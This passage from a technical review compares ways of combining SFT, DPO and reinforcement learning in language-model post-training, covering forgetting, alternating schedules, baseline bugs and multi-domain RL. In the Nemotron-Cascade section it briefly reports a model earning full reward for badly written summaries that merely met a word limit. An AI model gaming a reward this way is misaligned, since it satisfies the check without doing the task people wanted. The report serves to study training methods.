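
over the example answers, so it falls as the model makes them more probable. DPO takes a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt, and compares the model with a frozen reference model, π_ref:

m = ln[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − ln[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]

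f_DPO = average of ln(1 + e^(−βm))

The margin m measures how much more the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to m. The DPO loss depends only on this margin, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model gives the preferred answer 20% of the time, some third answer 80% of the time, and never the rejected one. Its DPO loss is zero, but SFT on the preferred answer would push that answer's probability to 100%. A model that always gives the preferred answer is optimal for both losses, so SFT and DPO are compatible when they use the same answers. But their data usually come from different sources, and then the two can conflict.

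### One long phase of each

Fernando and colleagues prove that sequential training doesn't always minimize the joint objective, λf_DPO + (1 − λ)f_SFT. For some data, T steps of DPO followed by T steps of SFT leave this objective above its minimum by at least a fixed amount, however large T is.

The proof needs only one weight, one preference pair and one example answer, which give the losses

f_DPO(w) = ln(1 + e^(w/2 + 5))

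f_SFT(w) = ln(1 + e^(−w/2))

DPO pushes w down and SFT pushes it up, and neither loss has an optimum where training would stop. With λ = 0.5, the joint optimum is at w = −5. Suppose training starts at 0. A long DPO phase takes w below −10, in ever smaller steps as the loss flattens. The two losses are mirror images around −5, so the SFT phase starts on a steeper part of its loss than the DPO phase did, and each of its steps is at least as long as the matching DPO step. After T steps of SFT, w is back at 0 or above, where the joint objective is at least 0.25 above its minimum. In this example, longer phases carry w slightly further to the right, so the gap slowly grows.

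The preference pair and the example answer conflict because the model has to fit both with a single weight. Their prompts differ, so the data don't contradict each other, and a model with more weights might treat the two prompts differently. The theorem therefore shows that sequential training can fail, but not that it usually does.

Fernando and colleagues also looked for conflict in their experimental datasets. They matched similar prompts across the two and found that the prompts were alike mostly in sentence structure, not meaning. Some similar prompts had very different answers, which suggests some inconsistency, but they consider this less conclusive than their constructed example.

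### A coin toss at every step

The first remedy, ALRIGHT, is the weighted coin toss described earlier, which chooses DPO with probability λ. Its average step is a step on the joint objective, so ALRIGHT is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, except that it picks the dataset at random as well as the batch.

With a learning rate of α₀/√T for all T steps, the expected gap at the end satisfies

gap ≤ [D²/α₀ + (2 + ln(T − 1))α₀M²]/(2√T)

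where D is the initial distance from the joint optimum and M limits the size of the gradients. (The paper's final formula multiplies D² by α₀ instead of dividing, but its proof leads to the version here.) The gap therefore shrinks at a rate of log T/√T. If D, M and α₀ are all 1, the bound is 0.06 after 10,000 steps and 0.008 after a million.

The proof tracks the squared distance between the weights and the joint optimum. On average, each step reduces this distance by an amount proportional to the current gap, apart from an error proportional to the squared learning rate. Since the distance can't fall below zero, the gaps can't stay large for long, which limits their average. A second argument limits how much worse the final weights can be than that average, which adds the logarithm. The proof requires convex losses, and the losses are convex if training changes only the model's output layer.

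The first part of the argument does not hold for long fixed phases. In the middle of a 500-step SFT phase, the next step is certain to be an SFT step, so its expected gradient is that of the SFT loss alone. The weights can move away from the joint optimum for hundreds of steps. If a fair coin picks the objective at each step, a run on one objective lasts two steps on average, and the chance that it reaches 20 steps is about one in 500,000.

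### Training whichever objective is further behind

The second remedy, MAXRIGHT, replaces the coin with a measurement. At each step it computes

λ(f_DPO − f*_DPO) and (1 − λ)(f_SFT − f*_SFT)

on the current batches, and trains on the objective with the larger value. Here f* is the lowest loss that training on one objective alone can reach, which the developer has to estimate beforehand.

MAXRIGHT targets a different compromise from ALRIGHT's. In the one-weight problem with curvatures of 10 and 1, the joint optimum is at 0.82, but MAXRIGHT with λ = 0.5 would hover around 0.52, where the two losses are equal. The larger loss is lower there than at the joint optimum (1.15 instead of 1.65), but their sum is higher (2.31 instead of 1.82). The convergence theorem covers ALRIGHT but not MAXRIGHT.

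Evaluating both losses at every step takes time, so a faster version evaluates both only every k steps. Between these evaluations, it updates the recorded loss only for the objective it is training on. It keeps using the old value for the other objective, even if that loss is rising.

Fernando and colleagues tested several values of k on Pythia-1B. When they checked at every step, training was slow, but it kept the balance set by λ and ended with both losses close to their lowest values. When they checked every 1,000 steps, or about one pass through the data, the losses oscillated widely and the model ended up far from the intended balance.

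This test provides clearer evidence on phase length than the earlier ones because the model, the data and the rule for choosing an objective stayed the same. Huang and colleagues changed how much training each dataset received, and Lesort and colleagues changed the total amount of training. However, k isn't exactly the phase length here, because the method can switch between checks. Rare checks also led to too many SFT steps, which could explain why the final balance was wrong, but not why the losses oscillated.

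### Results with Llama 3

The largest experiment trained Llama-3-8B with SFT on 24,000 instructions answered by GPT-4 and with DPO on 6,000 human preference pairs. Sequential training did SFT first and then DPO, with four passes through the data split three and one, two and two, or one and three. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo judged the model's answer better than the preferred answer in the preference dataset. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

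| Method | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 | MMLU, λ = 0.25 | MMLU, λ = 0.5 | MMLU, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| Mixed | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% |

Alternation won 84% to 88% of comparisons, while sequential training won 57% to 66%. Mixing did nearly as well as alternation, so most of the gain comes from avoiding two long phases.

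The MMLU differences are small and uneven. The paper states that both alternating methods consistently beat the baselines, but ALRIGHT scores slightly below sequential training at λ = 0.5, and MAXRIGHT has the lowest score at λ = 0.25. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* classifies the forgetting in this experiment as low, at about 2% on MMLU, and reports that widely used training pipelines cause far less forgetting than research on the subject suggests. It also notes that an average score can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

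The win rates are hard to interpret, though they look decisive. The sequential models finished with DPO, and the test prompts came from the preference dataset, so forgetting should have hurt these models least on this test. They probably lost because the judge favored what SFT had taught, since GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers and a closely related model judged the outputs. When asked what goes in a tackle box, a sequentially trained model replied in fragments, with a stage direction about taking a worm from a container, and suggested a gummy bear. The ALRIGHT model listed hooks, sinkers, lures and line. If DPO erased the detailed style of the SFT answers, that is still forgetting, but the win rate would then mostly measure how much of what SFT taught remained.

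The judge could also overlook mistakes. One winning answer recommended grinding coffee beans just before brewing, then suggested buying ground coffee instead of whole beans. The answers used for comparison were not always good either. One suggested teaching children to cooperate by punishing them when they don't.

The losses on Pythia-1B are stronger evidence of forgetting because they measure both objectives directly. They show the bias towards the last objective even when five passes of DPO were followed by only one of SFT.

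Both experiments used LoRA and the same two datasets, and neither model had more than 8 billion parameters. LoRA caused much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning in one of Guo and colleagues' tests, so sequential training might do worse with full fine-tuning. However, the stopping rule may have put sequential training at a disadvantage. The mixed and alternating runs could stop once they reached a target from an earlier ALRIGHT run, while the sequential runs had no such rule and may have trained for too long.

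### What mixing costs

Mixing took up to 58% longer than sequential training on Llama-3-8B and up to 53% longer on Pythia-1B. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took little more time than sequential training, and sometimes less. Mixing also raised GPU utilization by up to 37% on Pythia-1B, but by up to 7% on Llama-3-8B. Fernando and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results.

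Mixing takes longer partly because it processes more data in the same number of updates. A mixed update computes a gradient for each objective, while an alternating update computes a gradient for only one. A comparison at equal computing time would be fairer to mixing.

These figures leave out the extra training runs that the alternating methods need. MAXRIGHT needs a separate run on each objective to estimate its lowest loss, and the stopping rule needs a full ALRIGHT run. A developer who wants to try many values of λ can reuse these runs, but for a single model they may take more compute than mixing would.

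### When both losses use the same answers

In *LookAlike*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) also alternated between SFT and DPO, but with objectives that largely agree. Using 1,434 multiple-choice math questions, they trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model to produce the wrong answer that results from a mistake a student might make, and another to describe the mistake behind a wrong answer. The correct output was both the target for SFT and the preferred output for DPO, while the rejected outputs were the model's own failed attempts.

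| Training after initial SFT | Wrong answers matched | Mistakes described correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| Sum of the DPO and SFT losses | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Switching every batch | 50.8% | 57.2% |
| Switching every pass through the data | 51.6% | 56.6% |

Switching once per pass did about as well as switching at every batch. When Parikh and colleagues used other human-written answers as the rejected ones, the longer phases did better on both tasks. The theory of compatible objectives would predict this, since neither phase should undo much of the other's training. The result also limits what the MAXRIGHT test implies, because long phases seem to do harm mainly when the two datasets pull the model in different directions.

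Alternating between SFT and DPO scored up to 7.5 points higher than training on the summed loss. Parikh and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients in the sum, but there are other possible reasons. The summed loss multiplies the SFT term by a coefficient, so it may have given SFT less influence than alternation did. Alternation also replaces some DPO steps with SFT steps, which may have helped because DPO alone made this model's answers longer and less accurate after a few passes.

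A much smaller experiment found that the schedule hardly mattered. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the preferred answer and the wrong label was the rejected one. SFT alone reached 89.9% accuracy, DPO alone 89.5%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the ranking of the three is weak evidence that one schedule is better than another.

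### Does joint training beat sequential training?

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, reached the opposite conclusion from Fernando and colleagues. They studied ORPO, which trains on an SFT loss and a preference loss at the same time. With Llama 3.1 8B, this joint loss scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a length-adjusted test in which an AI judge compares answers. SFT followed by ORPO's preference loss alone scored 24.1%, slightly above the 23.4% for SFT followed by DPO. Keeping the SFT loss in the second phase lowered the score to 13.4%.

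The result is less of a contradiction than it seems. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same dataset for SFT and preferences, so the second phase was less likely to undo the first. They also measured only how highly the judge rated the answers, not how well the model retained its SFT training. ORPO's preference loss already rewards raising the preferred answer's probability, so the joint loss counts that goal twice. The best weight for the preference loss was the largest they tried, so a larger weight might have narrowed the gap.

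Other work supports keeping some SFT data in the second phase. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) combined the DPO loss with an SFT loss on separate answers that had no rejected counterparts. This worked better than DPO alone, but not as well as the paper's own method. The comparison shows that the extra data helped, but not that joint training on them works better than using them in an earlier SFT phase.

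Sequential training on conflicting preferences doesn't always cause severe forgetting. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained a model with DPO on harmlessness and then on helpfulness. After the first phase, the model ranked only 38% of the helpfulness pairs correctly, which suggests that the two objectives conflict. The second phase raised this to 58% and reduced the average margin on the harmlessness pairs by about a quarter, from 0.925 to 0.707. In this order and the reverse, the model still did better than a neutral baseline on the objective it had learned first.

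How much a model forgets may depend on which loss comes last. Under matched training conditions, *CapTrack* found that DPO preserved more of a model's existing abilities than SFT did. This fits the Pythia-1B runs in which one pass of SFT had a larger effect than five passes of DPO. It also supports the usual order of SFT then DPO for developers who train sequentially, although the Llama 3 win rates suggest that a final DPO phase can still overwrite much of what SFT taught.

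## Switching between imitation and reinforcement learning

SFT and DPO train a model on answers collected beforehand, while reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on its own attempts. Developers of reasoning models usually run one phase of SFT and then one of RL. In 2025 several research groups began combining SFT and RL throughout training and reported better results, but in many cases software bugs had weakened the SFT-then-RL runs they compared against.

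### Why imitation usually comes first

In RL for math, the model typically answers each question eight times, and a program gives each answer a reward R of 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = R − average R in the group

Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Without this division, if one answer in eight is correct, it has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer has one of −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 43% of the time for a question the model solves on 10% of attempts, and 92% of the time for one it solves on 1%.

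Even a very weak model can learn from every word of a worked solution, so an SFT phase can raise its success rate enough for RL to work. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo et al., 2025) describes SFT followed by RL as standard, but resource-intensive and hard to tune.

The two objectives are compatible on the training questions, because a model that reproduced every correct solution would also earn every reward. However, RL accepts any correct answer, whatever its length or style. Most of the experiments measure only the final model's reasoning skill, by counting the problems it solves. They don't measure whether it still writes like the demonstrations, so they don't show whether it has retained both goals.

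### Imitating only what the model cannot solve

*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps with either SFT or RL, and sorted 1,000 test questions by how often the original model solved them in eight attempts. RL helped more on questions the model already solved fairly often, and SFT helped more on those it had never solved. But SFT made the model fail some questions it had previously solved.

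Their method, ReLIFT, therefore uses RL by default and SFT only where RL has no signal:

1. The model answers a batch of 128 questions, eight times each, and a program grades the answers.
2. GRPO updates the model.
3. For each question with no correct answer, the program takes a worked solution by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and stores it in a buffer if its final answer is correct.
4. Once the buffer holds enough solutions (64 in the recommended setting), the model takes one SFT step on them and returns to RL.

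The SFT loss includes a small bonus for keeping the model's predictions varied, so that it continues to explore.

The length of each RL phase depends on how often the model fails. Early in training it fails often, so the buffer fills quickly and SFT steps are frequent. As the model improves, SFT steps become rarer, so the weight of SFT in the joint objective falls without the developer having to plan it.

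Ma and colleagues compared this schedule with three others by average score on five math benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark.

| Schedule | Score | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ReLIFT | 52.6 | 3,502 |
| SFT at fixed intervals, every eight RL steps | 49.1 | 3,716 |
| SFT on questions the model had sometimes solved | 45.5 | 5,268 |
| SFT after every RL step | 23.8 | 6,743 |

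RL alone scored 46.9, so adding SFT on the wrong questions lowered the score. SFT after every RL step scored below the 31.4 the model got without training. The demonstrations can't be harmful in themselves, since SFT alone scored 49.0. Ma and colleagues suspect that the two objectives conflicted. Answers under this schedule had also grown close to the limit of 8,192 tokens, so many probably ended before reaching a result. The schedule used many more demonstrations than ReLIFT, so it doesn't show that fast switching is harmful in general.

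Varying the buffer size gives better evidence about timing. Halving the buffer from 64 solutions to 32 made SFT steps about twice as frequent and lowered the average math score after 400 steps from 49.0 to 41.1. Admitting questions with one correct answer out of eight, and then those with two, made the buffer fill faster and raised the best size to 128 and then 256. The best setting at each of the three difficulty cutoffs scored about 49, which suggests that the frequency of SFT steps mattered more than the exact cutoff.

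Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), by Lv and colleagues, chooses between SFT and RL separately for each question. If the model's share of correct attempts is at or below a threshold, the question contributes an SFT loss. Otherwise, it contributes an RL loss. The threshold is zero for Qwen models and two in eight for Llama. One update can contain both kinds of loss, so HPT has no separate phases.

Other methods mix the two signals more closely. LUFFY adds a stronger model's solution to the group of attempts that GRPO compares, so the group contains a success even if the model fails every time. SRFT sums the SFT and RL losses in each batch, and Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a worked solution to continue.

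Lv and colleagues argue that SFT and RL don't conflict, because both gradients come from one objective:

average reward − μ × KL(demonstrations, model)

This shows that a developer can optimize the SFT and RL objectives together, but not that the two are compatible. The two losses in the one-weight problem also add up to a single objective, yet each step on one still undoes some of the progress on the other. Experiments are needed to find out whether SFT damages what a model has learned through RL.

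### SFT forgets more than RL

*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) at the same learning rate and with the same amount of data. SFT changed the weights much more than RL in every layer. When the researchers randomly undid half of the weight changes after training, the average score fell from 35.5 to 29.9 for RL, but only from 29.3 to 28.4 for SFT. The researchers infer that much of what SFT changes is unnecessary, and that an SFT phase can overwrite what the model learned from RL.

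Their method, MIFO, alternates between RL and SFT as ReLIFT does, but restricts SFT in two ways. It computes the SFT loss only on the words that the model is most uncertain about. It also freezes the groups of weights that changed most during RL, with recent phases counting more, and unfreezes them when RL resumes. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, plain alternation scored 34.0. Selecting uncertain words alone raised this to 39.2, freezing weights alone to 38.4, and both together to 40.0.

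These gains are indirect evidence about forgetting, because Yuan and colleagues measured final scores, not whether SFT phases erased particular skills that RL had taught. Forgetting also depends on the curvature of the loss as well as how far the weights move. Training on fewer words might also help by reducing overfitting.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025. They trained chat models on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including math and safety. The demonstrations for SFT came from a larger Llama model. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

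| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
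| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL caused far less forgetting than SFT in every row, and usually not because the model had learned less. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model didn't learn the new task as well, even with more passes through the data.

The researchers attribute the difference to RL's use of the model's own answers. They first ruled out two other explanations. Removing the usual KL penalty had little effect except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, made the model learn less but still caused little forgetting.

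RL shifts probability among answers the model already gives, whereas SFT has to make someone else's wording likely, even if the model would hardly ever have produced it. *Retaining by Doing* illustrates this with bell curves in place of a language model. If the model is a single curve, the curve has to move away from the old task to reach the new one, and the model forgets slightly more with RL than with SFT. If it has two curves, RL moves one to the new task and leaves the other almost unchanged, while SFT also takes probability away from the old task. In this example, RL's advantage therefore depends on whether the model can represent the two tasks separately.

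The proposed remedy is to have the model generate new SFT data at the start of every pass and keep only the correct answers. This matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Generating the answers only once, before training, still led to severe forgetting. But researchers added SFT to RL to help with questions the model never solves, and regeneration can't help with those because the model has no correct answers of its own to learn from.

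### Two bugs in the comparison

The case for interleaving also depended on it outperforming SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that many published comparisons of the two used faulty SFT runs.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a software library for training large models. A batch is often too large for a GPU's memory, so the software processes it in parts and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. When developers kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory to save space on the GPU, DeepSpeed gave the optimizer only the first part's gradient. If a batch was split into eight equal parts, seven eighths of its examples had no effect on the weights.

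The second bug affected how several training programs averaged the loss. They averaged it within each part of a batch and then averaged the results, although the parts contained different numbers of words. Every word should count equally, but if one part has 100 words and another has 900, each word in the shorter part counts nine times as much as a word in the longer one.

Limozin and colleagues measured both effects on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The faulty SFT run scored 48.3 on average. Fixing the loss raised this to 49.1, fixing the optimizer raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. A run in separate software with neither bug scored 53.8. The interleaved and mixed methods didn't use DeepSpeed, so its bug lowered only the scores of the baselines they were compared with.

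The table compares the corrected runs with the newer methods. The LUFFY and ReLIFT scores come from Limozin and colleagues' own runs, and the scores for the last three methods come from their developers.

| Method | Qwen, math | Qwen, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT then RL, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
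| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

On math, SFT followed by RL beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points with Qwen and by 22.2 with Llama. SRFT, a mixed method, still led outside math. It also led on the AMC competition problems by 74.3 to 73.2, but that difference is within the variation between runs. HPT, another mixed method, led on the math benchmark Minerva by 46.0 to 43.9.

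The single ReLIFT run scored about two points below the published result, but this doesn't change the conclusion, because even the scores Ma and colleagues published average 52.3 on their five math benchmarks, compared with 59.6 for the corrected sequence. They haven't released their SFT configuration, so it is an inference that the bugs affected their comparison. SRFT's baseline had a different problem. Its learning rate was a tenth of what the others used, and Limozin and colleagues found that this lowered its score by about five points.

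The Llama results show how much RL depends on early success. After SFT, Llama earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of RL. With ReLIFT and LUFFY, it started near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. ReLIFT's SFT steps may have been too weak to help. Those steps used 8,640 demonstrations and a learning rate of 0.000001 in the original Qwen experiment, while the separate SFT phase made three passes over 46,000 demonstrations at a learning rate fifty times higher.

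That difference also means interleaving may still be useful. Limozin and colleagues always used the full set of demonstrations for SFT, so they didn't test which method is better when demonstrations are scarce. Ma and colleagues did run SFT on 8,640 demonstrations followed by RL, which scored 50.8 against ReLIFT's 52.6, but the bugs may have weakened that run too. Limozin and colleagues also didn't try interleaving after a proper SFT phase, which they acknowledge might help.

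Interleaving doesn't clearly save computation. With a higher learning rate, a sequence with only 50 RL steps instead of 500 scored 55.6 on math and needed less than half as much computation as ReLIFT.

The correction also affects some of the evidence for MIFO. For the smaller Qwen model, Yuan and colleagues report the same SFT scores as Ma and colleagues on all six benchmarks, so they probably reused that baseline. MIFO's advantage over plain interleaving doesn't depend on that baseline.

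### Questions about images

SFT followed by RL isn't always the best choice. In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text, and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| SFT | 51.4% |
| SFT then RL | 51.4% |
| Interleaved SFT and RL | 53.6% |
| SFT hints that fade out during RL | 54.9% |
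| RL | 55.1% |

Interleaving SFT and RL produced results between those of SFT alone and RL alone. SFT improved answers to the hardest questions but worsened answers to easy ones, and these benchmarks contain many easy questions. It also made answers more than ten times as long. The later RL phase didn't undo this, even after the researchers cut SFT from four passes through the data to one.

The starting model already answered half of the questions correctly, so RL had plenty of signal to learn from without SFT. The study trained with LLaMA-Factory, which had the averaging bug and, in some configurations, the optimizer bug. The scores for SFT alone and for SFT followed by RL may therefore be too low, but the bugs can't explain why RL alone did so well.

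### Retaining an earlier task

*TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested retention directly. The method adds an SFT loss to RL whenever all eight attempts at a task fail, and lowers its weight to zero over 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B was trained first on either ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, or WebShop, a simulated online store, and then on the other. The table shows success rates after the second task, with GRPO as the RL algorithm.

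| Method | ALFWorld, learned first | WebShop, learned second | WebShop, learned first | ALFWorld, learned second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 74.4% | 2.8% | 64.3% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 69.3% | 18.3% | 29.4% | 64.2% |
| RL | 74.2% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| SFT then RL | 70.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 84.3% |
| TSRL | 75.5% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 85.2% |

RL alone hardly forgot the first task, as *Retaining by Doing* would predict. SFT followed by RL lost four to six points on it. TSRL kept all of its performance on the first task and learned the second one best. Its lead over SFT followed by RL was mostly smaller with DAPO, another RL algorithm. In a sequence of three tasks, RL alone retained slightly more than TSRL but learned the last task less well. The paper doesn't cite Limozin and colleagues, and it isn't clear whether the software bugs affected its SFT runs.

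SFT improved on RL alone only when its weight was lowered during training. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 80.9% when the weight fell to zero, 74.4% for RL without SFT, and 63.5% when the weight stayed at 1. A constant weight keeps pulling the model towards the demonstrations after it has found better solutions itself. The best schedule here therefore uses SFT to help RL at first and eventually drops it.

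In a larger test, Fu, Jiang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to search the web for answers to difficult questions. SFT followed by RL did slightly better than TSRL on the search task, scoring 14.5% compared with 13.4% on English questions and 35.2% compared with 33.7% on Chinese ones. But it lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, from 18.4% to 12.1%, while TSRL lowered it only to 17.3%.

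## Reinforcement learning on several domains in turn

RL caused little forgetting in most comparisons with SFT, so a developer might hope to train on math, code, chat and instruction following one after another without the model forgetting much. The alternative is to mix the domains in each batch, but their answers take different amounts of time to check. A program can check a math answer almost instantly, whereas code has to be run, so the math answers in a mixed batch would have to wait for the code. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) needed about 20 minutes to check one batch of 1,024 programs, and seven minutes after speeding up the process.

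Most published experiments go through the domains only once. A few return to a domain once, and only one method discussed here switches domains at every step. Most of the evidence is therefore about how training on later domains affects what the model learned from earlier ones, and little of it is about limit cycles.

### Nemotron-Cascade, stage by stage

Wang and colleagues trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in five RL stages after SFT. The first was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores chat answers. The second was instruction following, which rewarded the models for obeying rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. The last three stages were math, competitive programming and fixing bugs in real software. The table follows an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning first.

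| After stage | Chat | Instructions | Math | Programming | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Math | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Bug fixing | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

The model kept nearly all of its gains through the later stages. By the end, its chat and math scores were each about two points below their peaks. Instruction following was the exception, falling by 20.7 points during RLHF and recovering only in the stage that trained it. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which favored qualities people like even when they conflicted with strict rules, and to the similarity between the RLHF prompts and the test prompts.

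The conflict ran in the other direction too. In early experiments, rewarding only obedience to the rules lowered the chat score, because a badly written summary could earn full marks by staying under 300 words. For the model in the table, the solution was to train instruction following only on answers without reasoning. For models that always reason, Wang and colleagues changed the reward:

reward = 1 + sigmoid(z) if the answer obeys every rule, and 0 otherwise

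Here z is the reward model's score, standardized within the group of answers to the same prompt, and the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The chat objective therefore stays active during the instruction phase, but the 14-billion-parameter model still lost 2.9 points on chat in that phase.

Wang and colleagues offer several reasons for the low forgetting. The model trains on its own answers, so old behaviors keep appearing if they still earn rewards, which fits the findings of *Retaining by Doing*. The rewards are also mostly compatible, since less rambling helps in every domain. Finally, the developers kept the domains' prompts separate. Leaving math prompts in the RLHF data had lowered the model's score on a math competition by about 2%.

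The table supports the point about agreement. RLHF used no programming prompts, yet it raised the programming score by 10.5 points, compared with 4.1 for the programming stage. These objectives are largely compatible, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with conflicting ones. The table also compares each stage only with the one before, so it doesn't show whether mixed training would have done better.

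### A new order, and distillation to recover losses

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained for instruction following first and applied RLHF later, an order that Wang and colleagues had tried and found much worse. Instruction training still damaged chat performance in the new 30-billion-parameter model, but RLHF hardly affected instruction following, so it made sense to repair chat afterwards. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on the model and its training environments.

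The new RLHF phase was also much shorter, at about 30 steps instead of 800, and it included a KL penalty, which the first version lacked. It used a different reward model, one that reasons about pairs of answers before scoring them. Any of these changes could explain why the new phase did less damage.

Between instruction following and RLHF, the developers added two mixed phases. The first combined science questions, tool use and structured output, which had similar answer lengths and checking times and did not interfere with each other. The second, distillation, was meant to recover performance lost in earlier stages. For example, some RL stages had shortened the model's reasoning, which can make it worse at math.

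In distillation, the model writes an answer and a teacher for that domain evaluates every token:

advantage = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(model's probability)

Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the model does. The math teacher was the original SFT model, and the chat teacher was a copy of that model trained with RLHF. The third teacher was the best checkpoint from the first two RL stages. Because one teacher is the original model, this phase works a little like a proximal term, except that it pulls the model's outputs toward a reference instead of its weights, and uses a different reference for each domain.

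Distillation raised the score on difficult chat prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF reached 80.7 after 160 steps. In a math-only test, distillation raised the score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, compared with 91.0 after 25 steps of GRPO. The chat comparison overstates distillation's speed, though, because it leaves out the RLHF needed to train the chat teacher.

After distillation and RLHF, the model trained on long documents, programming and software engineering. The recipe is still a single pass, but a mixed phase in the middle revisits skills from earlier training.

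### Separate experts, merged afterwards

Meituan's *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes a 560-billion-parameter model whose developers rejected both mixed and sequential RL. In mixed RL, answer lengths differed so much between domains that successive batches were very different, and training on one domain hurt others. Sequential RL partly solved these problems, but it was slow and made it hard to go back and improve an early domain once later stages had begun.

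Meituan instead trained three experts from the same SFT model, one each for science and math, code, and tool use. Each could have its own settings. For example, the maximum answer length grew during training for code but stayed fixed for the other two. The developers then computed how each expert's weights had changed:

τ_i = w_i − w_SFT

They rescaled these changes so that no expert dominated just because its weights had moved further, and dropped some redundant changes. Where the experts' changes went in different directions, they removed the ones in the minority direction. They then added the remaining changes to the SFT model to produce a single model.

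Training the three experts separately keeps learning in one domain from erasing another, so any interference appears when the experts are merged. The recipe still includes some sequential training, because the merged model then went through a general RL stage covering writing, instruction following and safety. Meituan cites its experience with large runs as the reason for its choice, but doesn't report results for the same model with sequential or mixed training.

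### How much the order matters

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, compared the schedules directly on a 4-billion-parameter model. They used 5,000 training examples from each domain and GRPO in every phase. Training on math and then science gave 83.3% on math and 40.8% on science, slightly better than training on either alone. The opposite order gave 77.8% and 25.4%.

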